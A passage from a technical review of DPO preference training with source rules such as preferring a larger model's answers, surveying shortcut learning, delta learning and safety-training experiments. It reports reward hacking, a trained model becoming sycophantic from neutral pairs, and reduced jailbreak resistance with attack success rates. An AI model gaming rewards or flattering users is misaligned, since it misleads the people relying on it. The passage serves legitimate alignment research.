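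Networks can also rely more on an available feature than on a more predictive one. Hermann and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data with two features. One predicted the class 90% of the time. The other, the shortcut, predicted it less well but had a stronger signal. When that signal was strong enough, the networks relied more on the shortcut. An image network shown coloured shapes also relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller one's colour predicted the class better. Source markers such as citations are a harder case, because they may be both more available and more predictive than the intended property.

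The two qualities aren't fully separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background often matches the type of bird and can serve as a shortcut. The shortcut was easier to learn when it correlated more strongly with the true label. In the same experiments, the network learned another shortcut more slowly than the true label at first, but that shortcut still strongly influenced its predictions. So a developer can't rule out a marker just because the model doesn't pick it up early.

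Simplicity bias is the general tendency of models to learn simple patterns first. Its effect depends on which pattern is simpler and on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a telltale pixel to images of handwritten digits and varied its brightness. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature, and stochastic gradient descent did better than Muon, an optimizer that learns features more evenly. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better.

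### What more data can and can't change

Moya and colleagues split a trained model's shortfall in deployment into estimation error and shift error. Estimation error comes from the finite number of pairs and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Shift error comes from features whose link to quality differs between training and deployment. Shift error depends on $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, which describe the sources, so more pairs from the same sources don't reduce it.

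A spurious weight does no harm while the training correlation holds, as Moya and colleagues accept. Their result concerns what happens when the correlation breaks. Under a source rule, training itself can break it. Citations indicated tool use in the dataset, but a model that has learned to prefer them may add them to answers it wrote without a tool.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why more data might help after all. It treats learning as compression, where the goal is to minimize the combined length of two descriptions, one of the model's rule and one of the labels that the rule doesn't predict. A complex feature is worth learning only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the rule. The reduction grows with the number of examples, so a learner with more data can move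 from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature.

In the tool example, learning correctness would save 0.047 nats per pair if there were no citations. For a model that already uses citations, it saves only about 0.010, so it takes about 4.5 times as many pairs before correctness is worth learning. More data can therefore help the model learn correctness in addition to citations, but it won't make the model drop citations, because they still predict the label. Marty and colleagues also describe cases in which more data makes a model worse, because the model becomes able to learn complex but unreliable cues.

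### When the pairs can identify the property

Could a better learner work out from the pairs alone that correctness matters and citations don't? Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a causal question. They compare a pair of answers to a medical treatment and the label to its outcome, and ask how the label would change if someone changed one feature of an answer and left the rest alone. Existing pairs are enough to answer this if four conditions hold:

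- **Consistency:** the recorded label is the one that this pair of texts would receive.
- **No unobserved confounding:** no hidden factor influences both which texts appear and which one wins.
- **Sufficiency:** the features include everything in the texts that affects the preference.
- **Overlap:** every combination of features has some chance of appearing.

In the tool example, a wrong answer with citations sometimes loses to a correct answer without them. Because of this overlap, the exact optimum can give each feature its own weight. If citations and correctness always occurred together, no amount of data could separate them.

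But a source rule violates the condition on confounding, because the source determines both the text and the label. Neither citations nor mistakes have a causal effect on the label, since removing the citations from a chosen answer or correcting the mistake in a rejected one wouldn't change it. Information about which feature is intended has to come from elsewhere, such as a judge who reads the answers, a correctness check, or pairs built so that the markers don't differ.

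Taking the two answers from different sources isn't a problem in itself. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explicitly allow it, but in their framework a person reads both answers and labels the preferred one.

Weak overlap can reduce accuracy even when labels depend on the text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took answers already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and labeled them with a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following the rest. They trained reward models on datasets with different correlations between the two scores. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs from the same distribution fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs where the scores were negatively correlated fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. A developer who tested only on pairs from the original distribution would have missed most of the drop. Kobalczyk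 and van der Schaar attribute it to limited data, since the features still overlapped.

A second experiment removed the overlap. The reward models had to predict the preferences of two groups of users, one that cared about helpfulness and one that cared about harmlessness. When each group wrote only its own kind of prompt, all three model designs scored below 55% on the other kind. When the prompts were partly mixed, the design trained to discard information about which group a prompt came from did best. A similar method might hide the source from a model trained with a source rule, but it could also discard information about correctness, because correctness is itself evidence of the source.

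The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that data from several environments can allow identification under weaker assumptions. Several pairs of sources with different habits might provide such data.

### Are real networks like this?

The most serious objection to Moya and colleagues' theory is that language models aren't log-linear. Training can change the features as well as their weights, and the margins in DPO often grow well beyond 1. The formulas might therefore be accurate only for a model that isn't used in practice.

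Moya and colleagues reply with experiments in which their assumptions fail. In one, they gave each item a hidden quality, along with some features that measured it and other, spurious features that only correlated with it. They mixed the features with a fixed random network, then trained a second network on preferences between items. When the spurious features indicated the worse item, the second network picked the better one only about 25% of the time, and its accuracy stayed the same as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

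They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to choose between two hotels described in the prompt. The better hotel depended on attributes such as price, distance and star rating. Irrelevant attributes, such as the street number and the size of the lobby, correlated almost perfectly with quality in the 5,000 training pairs. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar pairs, 74% when the irrelevant attributes were unrelated to quality, and 64% when their relation to quality was reversed.

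In the hotel experiment, a real language model relied on spurious features but also partly learned the intended property, since 64% is better than chance. The experiment doesn't directly test a source rule, because the model chose between options instead of writing answers, the labels always favoured the better hotel, and the correlation of 0.99 was stronger than most source markers are likely to have.

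A follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), derives a rule for choosing the extra training pairs that should most reduce spurious reliance in log-linear policies. Selecting pairs with versions of that rule also worked better than random selection in neural networks and language models. This is indirect evidence that the log-linear analysis can be useful even where its exact numbers are wrong.

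The simplification may understate the problem. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models relied on the more available feature about as much as an optimal classifier would. Adding a single layer of nonlinear units made networks rely on it too much, and deeper networks relied on it even more.

The way DPO computes rewards may also favour source markers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of reward model trained with the same data, loss and language model. One used the implicit reward, as DPO does, and the other computed a score from the model's internal representation of the answer. The implicit version relied more on superficial cues in individual tokens and often generalized worse, especially when the wording changed. Many source markers, including citations and formatting, are such cues.

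Pretraining can instead favor the intended property. For example, the version of RoBERTa with the most pretraining learned true labels before it learned the errors in its weak labels. If a language model already represents correctness clearly, correctness may be easy enough to learn that it can compete with a marker, and a short training run could then help.

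## Experiments in which the intended property was learned

Several models trained with a source rule improved at mathematics and at following instructions, even though source markers often have the advantage in theory. A change of style alone shouldn't help much with either skill. The strongest evidence comes from Geng and colleagues, who set out to show that training on a pair of answers can improve a model that already writes better answers than either of them.

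### The delta learning hypothesis

Supervised fine-tuning on examples worse than a model's own work tends to make the model worse. Geng and colleagues propose that preference pairs are different. According to their delta learning hypothesis, a model can learn from the quality delta, the gap in quality between two answers, even if both answers are poor. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The hypothesis is that there are natural pairs with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$ that meet two conditions:

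- **Low absolute quality:** the chosen answer is no better than what the model can already write, so fine-tuning on it would harm the model or at best do nothing.
- **Extrapolated gain:** preference training on the pair makes the model better than the chosen answer.

The claim is only that such pairs exist, and how common they are remains open. It agrees with the ideal formula for DPO, which depends on the ratio between the two sources rather than the quality of either one alone.

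A pilot study supported the idea. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback and removed all answers written by models that ranked near or above the small Llama 3 models they wanted to train. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining chosen answers lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. GPT-4's scores determined which answers were preferred, so the pilot tested training on weak answers but not choosing the preferred answer by its source.

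### Three headings over two

In a more controlled test, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for answers with an exact number of headings, checked the counts with a program, and trained the same model on 16,384 examples. But the training and test prompts asked for bold sections without giving a number.

| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings written afterwards |
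|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings reduced the number of headings it wrote, as expected, since it normally writes about six. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81. Reversing the preference lowered the number, and pairs with equal numbers of headings hardly changed it, so the increase came from the difference between the answers, not from a general effect of DPO.

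The ideal formula can't predict the figure of 81, because neither source wrote such an answer. The model must have generalized from preferring three headings over two to treating more headings as better, and in one published sample it made nearly every word a heading. This is a clear case of learning the intended property, but headings are also a typical source marker. If a developer had wanted correctness, but the favoured source had also used one more heading per answer, the same training might have had much the same effect.

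### A model's own answers over a weaker sibling's

The next test used general quality instead of a countable feature. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each answered 50,000 prompts. Geng and colleagues then trained the larger model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's, without checking which answer in each pair was better. Because the larger model had written every chosen answer, none could be better than what it already wrote.

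The model's average on the eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. It improved on seven and got worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. When the smaller model's answers were chosen, the average fell to 63.2. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7.

A gain of 0.4 points could easily be noise. The 1.1-point difference between the two orders is better evidence, because both runs used the same texts and differed only in the labels.

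### Matching a judged dataset

The largest experiment replaced the judged pairs of the Tülu 3 recipe with a size rule. The model in training was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model fresh from supervised fine-tuning. Geng and colleagues tried three pairs of small models and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks:

| Preference pairs | Chosen model's own average | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
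| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 pairs, judged by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

The best size rule matched the judged data, although GPT-4o rated its chosen answers lower, at an average of 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44 for those in the Tülu 3 data. The 0.4-point lead means little because Geng and colleagues reported the best of five random seeds, as the Tülu 3 developers had done. The rule also worked on another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's own judged data. Curci and colleagues could not reproduce such gains with other models, and the reasons are still disputed.

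### What the Tülu model learned

The model trained on the Qwen 3B-over-1.5B pairs improved most on AlpacaEval 2, where its score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. A language model judges the answers in that test, so style could account for part of the increase. The average on the other benchmarks still rose from 61.7 to 66.1, the same as with the Tülu 3 data.

About 85% of the total gain came on benchmarks where Qwen 3B was better than the Tülu model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the Tülu model's score rose from 31.2 to 42.6, but Qwen 3B scores 63.1, so the chosen answers may simply have been good examples. Instruction following is a better example of extrapolation, because the Tülu model's score on IFEval rose from 71.3 to 78.6 although Qwen 3B scores only 64.0. The Tülu model gained between 0.2 and 2.1 points on three tests where Qwen 3B is much weaker, which cover factual recall, reading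 and general reasoning.

However, DPO with Qwen 3B's answers as the chosen ones helped more than supervised fine-tuning on Qwen 72B's answers, so plain imitation doesn't explain the results.

A simple preference for length is also an unlikely explanation, since the chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 776. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit, so the average may not describe a typical pair. When they read some of the pairs, they found that the larger model sometimes solved a mathematics problem that the smaller one got wrong, and sometimes explained its reasoning where the smaller one gave only the answer. Working step by step is a visible habit that also helps a model reach correct answers, so a model that picks it up learns a style and becomes more correct at the same time.

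The Tülu model also learned some unwanted behavior. Its average resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B, the source of the chosen answers, is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the ideal formula would predict a drop. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on the Llama 3B and Llama 1B pair also lowered the score, to 82.0, even though Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B. The judged Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suggest that the prompts shared by all these datasets are partly responsible.

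*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar side effect of size-based pairs. The trained model acquired a tendency to agree with the user from pairs with neutral content, and swapping the chosen and rejected models sharply changed the results. The choice of which model supplies the preferred answers therefore also affects behavior the developer did not mean to train.

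### How large the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues also trained on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with the larger model's answer always chosen. To measure the average quality delta for each pairing, they had GPT-4o rate 10,000 answers from each model on a five-point scale.

The trained model's score rose with the delta up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data followed the same trend. Tülu 3 and the 3B-over-1.5B pairs both have deltas above that level, which would explain why such different datasets gave similar results.

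The quality of the chosen answers also mattered. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the Tülu model, gave a smaller gain than expected from their delta. Once the source of the chosen answers was about as good as the model in training, a better source added little to the gain.

Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse. Both runs showed likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most harm when both answers are far better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

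### How often the larger model is better

The size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B-over-1.5B pairs. For comparison, Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. When they relabelled the pairs with GPT-4o's preferences and trained again, the average score fell from 63.4 to 62.9. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels also wrote AlpacaEval answers about 200 characters longer, which suggests that those labels introduced a length bias.

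Agreement with a judge doesn't show that the labels are right, because the judge and the rule could favour the same stylistic features. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares size labels with reference answers. Only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs had one correct and one wrong answer, and in most of the others both were wrong. Where only one answer was correct, the size label was right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on agentic tasks, but only about 66% on reasoning tasks.

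About 20 of every 100 reasoning pairs differ in correctness. The rule labels about 13 of these correctly and 7 incorrectly, for a net signal of 6 or 7 pairs, which a consistent difference in style could outweigh.

Size rules can also fail within a single model family. The same study trained Qwen3-8B on pairs that preferred answers from the 7B version of ZeroSearch, a family of search models, over answers from the 3B version. Qwen3-8B's score on MuSiQue, a question-answering test, fell by 1.3 points.

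### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove that delta learning can work in a simple model of classification. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent random numbers. A hidden direction $\theta^*$ determines the true label, which is 1 if $x$ lies on the same side as $\theta^*$ and 0 otherwise. The student and its two teachers are also directions, and the accuracy of each depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$:

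$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{angle}}{180^\circ}$$

Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of these angles for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher, so that a higher cosine means higher accuracy. For every input, the better teacher's label $y_c$ is the chosen answer and the worse teacher's label $y_r$ is the rejected one, even when $y_c$ is wrong. The proof uses a simpler loss than DPO's, the log-probability of the rejected label minus that of the chosen one. Each training step then moves the student in the direction

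$$(y_c - y_r)\,x$$

The student moves towards the better teacher's label when the teachers disagree and doesn't move when they agree. Averaged over all inputs, the movement is proportional to $\theta_c - \theta_r$, the difference between the teachers' directions when both have length one.

This difference always points partly towards the truth, because its component along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however weak both teachers are. The remaining component comes from the teachers' errors. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of the three directions that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. At the start of training, the student improves if

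$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e_0\cdot(e_c-e_r)$$

The left side is the useful signal. The right side is large only if the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. Any error the teachers share cancels out.

In high dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the right side is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues give the example of an 80% accurate student and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student.

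However, the improvement can be very small. If all the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular to one another, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. Training about twice as long brings it back to 80%, and with further training it falls towards 57%. The theorem shows that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student, but it doesn't explain gains as large as the Tülu model's.

It also leaves out the main difficulty with source rules. The teachers' answers are single labels, so they can't contain headings or citations. The closest equivalent to a source marker would be a large error that only one teacher makes. The student would still improve at first unless it already leaned toward that error, but the gain would be smaller and the useful period of training shorter.

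### Reasoning, right and wrong

Experimenters can rule out style as an explanation by making the two answers nearly identical. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and made the rejected versions by replacing the digits in each reasoning step with random ones, leaving the wording unchanged. DPO on these pairs raised the accuracy of Falcon2-11B from 55.4% to 58.9% on new problems of the same kind, and from 30.7% to 35.0% on a harder algebra test. Differences in length or phrasing can't explain these gains, though the model could have learned to spot implausible numbers without following the argument.

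Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested delta learning on the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They trained it on 16,500 mathematics problems. The chosen answers came from s1-7B, which solves 18.5% of the problems in a 2024 competition where Nemotron solves 61.0%. The rejected answers came from s1-3B, which is weaker still. Supervised fine-tuning on the s1-7B answers made Nemotron worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it. It improved about as much with pairs from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, for which a program had checked that the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong.

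Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected answers and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. Nemotron's mathematics scores hardly changed, but its science and coding scores rose steadily, although all the training problems were mathematical. Lee and colleagues suggest that Nemotron was already too good at mathematics to gain much. Another language model rated the reasoning on a five-point scale for step coherence, meaning how well each step follows from the last. The gap between chosen and rejected answers grew from 0.96 to 2.08 as the chosen source improved.

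In Lee and colleagues' most surprising experiment, Nemotron-4B wrote both answers in every pair. They built four datasets from the same 3,500 problems, one for each combination of a right or wrong chosen answer with a right or wrong rejected answer. The starting model averaged about 71.1% on mathematics, and training on any of the four datasets improved it, even the one that preferred wrong answers to right ones. Scores ranged from 71.9% when both answers were wrong to 73.0% when the chosen answer was right and the rejected one was wrong.

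Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final answer. But if a difference in quality of any kind had caused the gains, reversing the pairs should have lowered the scores, as it did for Geng and colleagues. The conclusion would hold only if the wrong solutions in the reversed pairs were as well reasoned as the right ones, which seems unlikely. More plausibly, something common to all four runs raised the scores. This may be the choice of checkpoint, since Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing version of each model from shortly before training converged, which tends to inflate gains of one or two points. The difference between the runs, which is at most 1.1 points, is a better measure of the effect of correctness itself.

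They also tried to find which aspect of reasoning mattered most. From the pairs that preferred s1-32B's answer to s1-3B's, they selected those with the largest gap in one rated quality at a time. Training on only 5,000 such pairs worked about as well as training on all 16,500, and selecting for step coherence worked most consistently. However, the ratings overlap too much to single out one quality. Of the 1,000 pairs with the largest gap in step coherence, 87% were also among the top 1,000 for coherence of the overall strategy.

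### The size rule in Olmo 3

The developers of *Olmo 3* compared a size rule with judged pairs while they built the non-reasoning version of their model. They trained an early 7-billion-parameter version on each kind of data and on a mixture of both:

| Preference pairs | Average of nine benchmarks | MATH | IFEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 47.7 |
| Best judged pairs | 57.4 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 53.6 |
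| Size rule | 57.6 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 49.5 |
| Both | 60.4 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 66.9 |

Models trained on the two kinds of pairs had almost the same average score but different strengths. The size rule helped much more with mathematics but made the model worse at following instructions. The mixture did best overall, although more than two thirds of its lead over the size rule alone came from BIG-Bench Hard.

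A wider quality gap also helped the judged pairs. The developers' updated judging method initially averaged 55.4. Adding answers from weak models raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer raised it to 57.4.

Both kinds of data also had a length bias. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one by at least 564 tokens under the size rule and 538 under the judge. The developers corrected for this in the final dataset. A model trained on uncorrected pairs had higher benchmark scores right after DPO but improved less steadily in the reinforcement learning that followed, so those scores were a poor guide to which model would be the better starting point.

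More data didn't always help. Scores on chat and logic puzzles peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition mathematics kept rising beyond that. The developers treated dataset size as a setting to tune and consider early stopping important.

### The gap or the chosen answer?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) dispute the importance of the gap, arguing in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answers largely determines how well DPO works. They started from the same Tülu model as Geng and colleagues, used a reward model to score five answers to each prompt, and varied either the chosen or the rejected answers while holding the other fixed.

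When the best UltraFeedback answer was always chosen, AlpacaEval 2 scores stayed between 33.6 and 36.5, whatever the quality of the rejected answer. When the worst answer was always rejected, better chosen answers raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. In a further test, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers the same and widened the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Better chosen answers at a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

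These results are good evidence that the chosen answers matter, but they don't refute delta learning. Even the pairs in which a low-quality answer was chosen over the worst one raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 25.8 and a truthfulness score from 46.8 to 56.1. However, on Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, similar pairs lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5.

Pan and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that it is unreasonable to expect a model to do much better than the answers it learns to prefer. They derive the same ideal policy as Won and colleagues and emphasize the case in which it equals the chosen source. But with a smaller $\beta$, the ideal policy overshoots the chosen source. They also show that DPO is close to supervised fine-tuning when the rejected answers come from the current model throughout training, which describes self-play more than training on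 two fixed sources. In the pilot study by Geng and colleagues, fine-tuning on the weak chosen answers hurt the model, while DPO on the same pairs helped it, so the two methods can't be equivalent in general.

The results of the two sets of experiments are easier to reconcile than the claims based on them. Geng and colleagues found that widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers stops helping beyond a certain point, and the gaps in Pan's datasets may already have been past it. This is hard to check because the two teams measured quality on different scales. The scaling experiment by Lee and colleagues doesn't resolve the question either, because each stronger source of chosen answers both improved those answers and widened the gap.

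## Experiments in which marks of the source were learned

The size rule worked very well for Geng and colleagues but barely worked for Curci and colleagues, who tried it on seven models. For all seven, answers from many models ranked by a judge gave better results on average.

### A size rule that barely helped

Curci and colleagues started from a preference dataset built for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model that had just been through supervised fine-tuning. In that dataset, many models answered the prompts and a language model ranked the answers. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with one from a larger model and one from a smaller model of the same family, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. They did this with five pairs of models, each time training for 1,000 steps with 128 answer pairs per step. The scores below are changes in the average of four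 benchmarks, which started at 38.75.

| Preference pairs | Change in average score | Pairs in which the chosen answer is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | +4.80 | 55% |
| Qwen 3, 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 | 81% |
| Qwen 3, 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 | 82% |
| OLMo 2, 32B over 1B | −0.44 | 44% |
| Gemma 2, 27B over 9B | −0.53 | 87% |
| OLMo 2, 7B over 1B | −0.88 | 48% |

The five size rules averaged −0.14.

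In the three pairs that made the model worse, even the rejected answers came from a stronger model than the one in training. OLMo2-1B-Instruct is the finished version of the model in training, OLMo2-1B-SFT. It solves 67% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 52% for OLMo2-1B-SFT and 80% for Gemma 9B. DPO was therefore training the model away from answers that were often better than its own, which is what Geng and colleagues suspected when their 72B-over-32B pairs did harm. This can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo2-1B-Instruct also beats the four other models that Curci and colleagues trained on all five pairs. The OLMo 32B-over-1B pairs were still the best or second-best size rule for each of those four.

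With judged data, six other models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters gained 0.5 to 3.8 points on seven benchmarks. With the Qwen 4B-over-0.6B pairs, three of them gained 0.2 to 1.6 points and the other three lost 0.7 to 3.0. Mistral 7B was a partial exception to the pattern, gaining only 0.5 points with judged data and 0.8 with the Gemma pairs.

IFEval, a test of instruction following, accounts for two fifths to four fifths of the gap between judged data and the average size rule in the five models trained on all the pairs. A judge can reject an answer that ignores a word limit, but a size rule picks the larger model's answer regardless. If the larger model wasn't much better at following instructions, part of the failure may have nothing to do with style. The size rule in Olmo 3 also lowered IFEval scores, although the one in Geng and colleagues' main experiment raised them.

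### Signs of a shortcut in training

Curci and colleagues blame source markers. Their first evidence is reward accuracy, the share of training pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. It was about 27% higher with fixed pairs than with judged data, without a matching gain on the benchmarks. They call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving at the task.

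They reason that the prompts and the underlying difference in quality are the same in both datasets, so a model that learned quality should rank both sets of pairs about equally well. But the two datasets contain different answers, so the difference in quality may not be the same. A judge also makes errors that nobody could predict from the text, which limits reward accuracy on judged data. High reward accuracy under a source rule still suggests that the model has found a marker, unless the larger model's answers are nearly always recognizably better. In the tool example, a model that had learned only correctness would agree with the rule's labels just 60% of the time.

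Fixed pairs also required much lower learning rates. At the higher rates Curci and colleagues tried, performance on these pairs fell sharply, sometimes below the starting point, so they extended the search down to $10^{-8}$. At such low rates, a change of a few tenths of a point may mean only that training hardly changed the model. They compared six models before extending the search, so the losses in that comparison are probably larger than necessary.

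### Eleven formatting features

Length is the most obvious marker in these pairs. The chosen answer was longer in more than 80% of the Qwen and Gemma pairs, typically by 500 to 700 characters. But length alone can't explain the failures, because the OLMo pairs had almost no difference in length, and training OLMo2-1B-SFT on them gave worse results than training it on the Qwen pairs. The length-adjusted loss also weakens the incentive to write more.

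Curci and colleagues therefore looked for other markers in answers to GSM8K problems. They recorded eleven features of each answer, including boxed results, bold text, bullet points, numbered lists and the number of LaTeX symbols, but not its length. Then they trained a logistic regression to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It reached an AUC of 83% on an OLMo pair with little length difference, and 100% on a second pair, which they picked to show how extreme the problem can get.

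Some of these markers may be part of a correct answer. If a prompt asks for the result in a box, boxing it is part of answering well. Curci and colleagues reply that a required marker would appear in both answers and so couldn't distinguish them. That assumes both models follow the instruction equally well. If the larger model complies more often, the marker partly reflects a skill that the developer wants.

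The test also covers only mathematics, while the training prompts include coding and instruction following. Curci and colleagues don't report how well the same classifier does on the judged pairs, so it's hard to say how unusual 83% is.

The biggest gap in the argument, which the researchers admit, is that they never removed the markers and trained again. They considered this impractical for a large dataset in which the markers vary by subject and can't be listed in advance. They tested the argument indirectly by drawing answers from more models without adding a judge. This helped three of the four trained models, though much less than judged data did.

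### Safety training with a stronger model's answers

Wang and colleagues found a clearer failure in safety training. They fine-tuned six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on general and safety data, then trained each with DPO on 10,000 safety-related prompts. Only the answers and labels changed from run to run. Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of 100 harmful test requests for which GPT-4o gave the model's reply the worst of five ratings.

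In the first two columns of results below, a source rule picks the winner. In the third, a reward model picks the best and worst answers from a pool of eleven models. In the fourth, people label the pairs. In the last, the reward model picks the best and worst of several answers from the model being trained.

| Model | GPT-4o over own | Larger model over own | Pool of 11, ranked | Human labels | Own answers, ranked |
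|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 47% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 50% | 30% | 27% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30% | 33% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 62% | 5% | 25% | 3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 66% | 69% | 30% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66% | 68% | 39% | 41% | 29% |
| Average | 54% | 55% | 22% | 26% | 14% |

A third source rule, which preferred the original dataset's human-chosen answers to the model's own, averaged 57%. With 100 requests, differences of a few points between individual cells could be noise, but the gap between the source rules and everything else is far too large to be noise. Experiments with prompts from a second safety dataset gave a similar pattern.

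When GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps and stayed there, whereas with the model's own ranked answers it stayed fairly high and declined slowly. Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers. Its scores on the GPT-4o pairs clustered near 1 for chosen answers and near 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap, but its scores on the model's own answers overlapped heavily.

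Across all the models and datasets, attack success was high when the classifier separated the two sides almost perfectly, lowest at moderate separability, and somewhat higher again when the two sides were hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues suggest that in the last case, the answers barely differed in safety or the labels contradicted one another. A safe reply and a harmful one should be distinguishable, so zero separability isn't a sensible target.

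Style is one possible reason the source rules failed. Another is that they reject the model's own answer even if it was a proper refusal. These models had already been through safety fine-tuning, so many of their answers were probably refusals, and DPO would have made those less likely too. A variant described by Wang and colleagues avoids this mistake by having a reward model rank the GPT-4o answer against the model's own. They don't list its attack success rates, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. They also don't give the rates before DPO, so it's unclear whether the source rules made the models less safe or only failed to make them safer.

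The researchers' own attempts to find the responsible marker failed. They started with the pairs in which the dataset's answer was preferred to the model's own, which had given an attack success rate of 51%, and removed one difference at a time. The rate was 49% after they matched the average length of the two sides, 60% after they stripped out stray formatting (such as list symbols and leftover speaker labels), and 53% after they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. These results are evidence against any one of these differences being the cause by itself, but not much evidence against style in general, because many weak markers together can predict a label very well even after the strongest is removed.

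Results on a second measure in the same study hint that models picked up some of the style of safe answers without the substance. This measure counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrase from a set list. Training on the ranked pool of eleven models gave the lowest success rate, or tied for it, on all six models. For Mistral 7B v0.3, the rate was 12% with the pool and 68% with the model's own answers. GPT-4o's ratings reversed the order for every model. So the models trained on the pool used more of the stock refusal phrases, but more of their replies were seriously harmful.

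Wang and colleagues found no such divide on general tasks. When they repeated the comparison with 10,000 general prompts, each model's average on five multiple-choice benchmarks varied by at most two points. Some individual scores varied more. Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 50% on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, after training on the GPT-4o pairs, compared with 43% and 39% after training on its own ranked answers.

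### Planted cues

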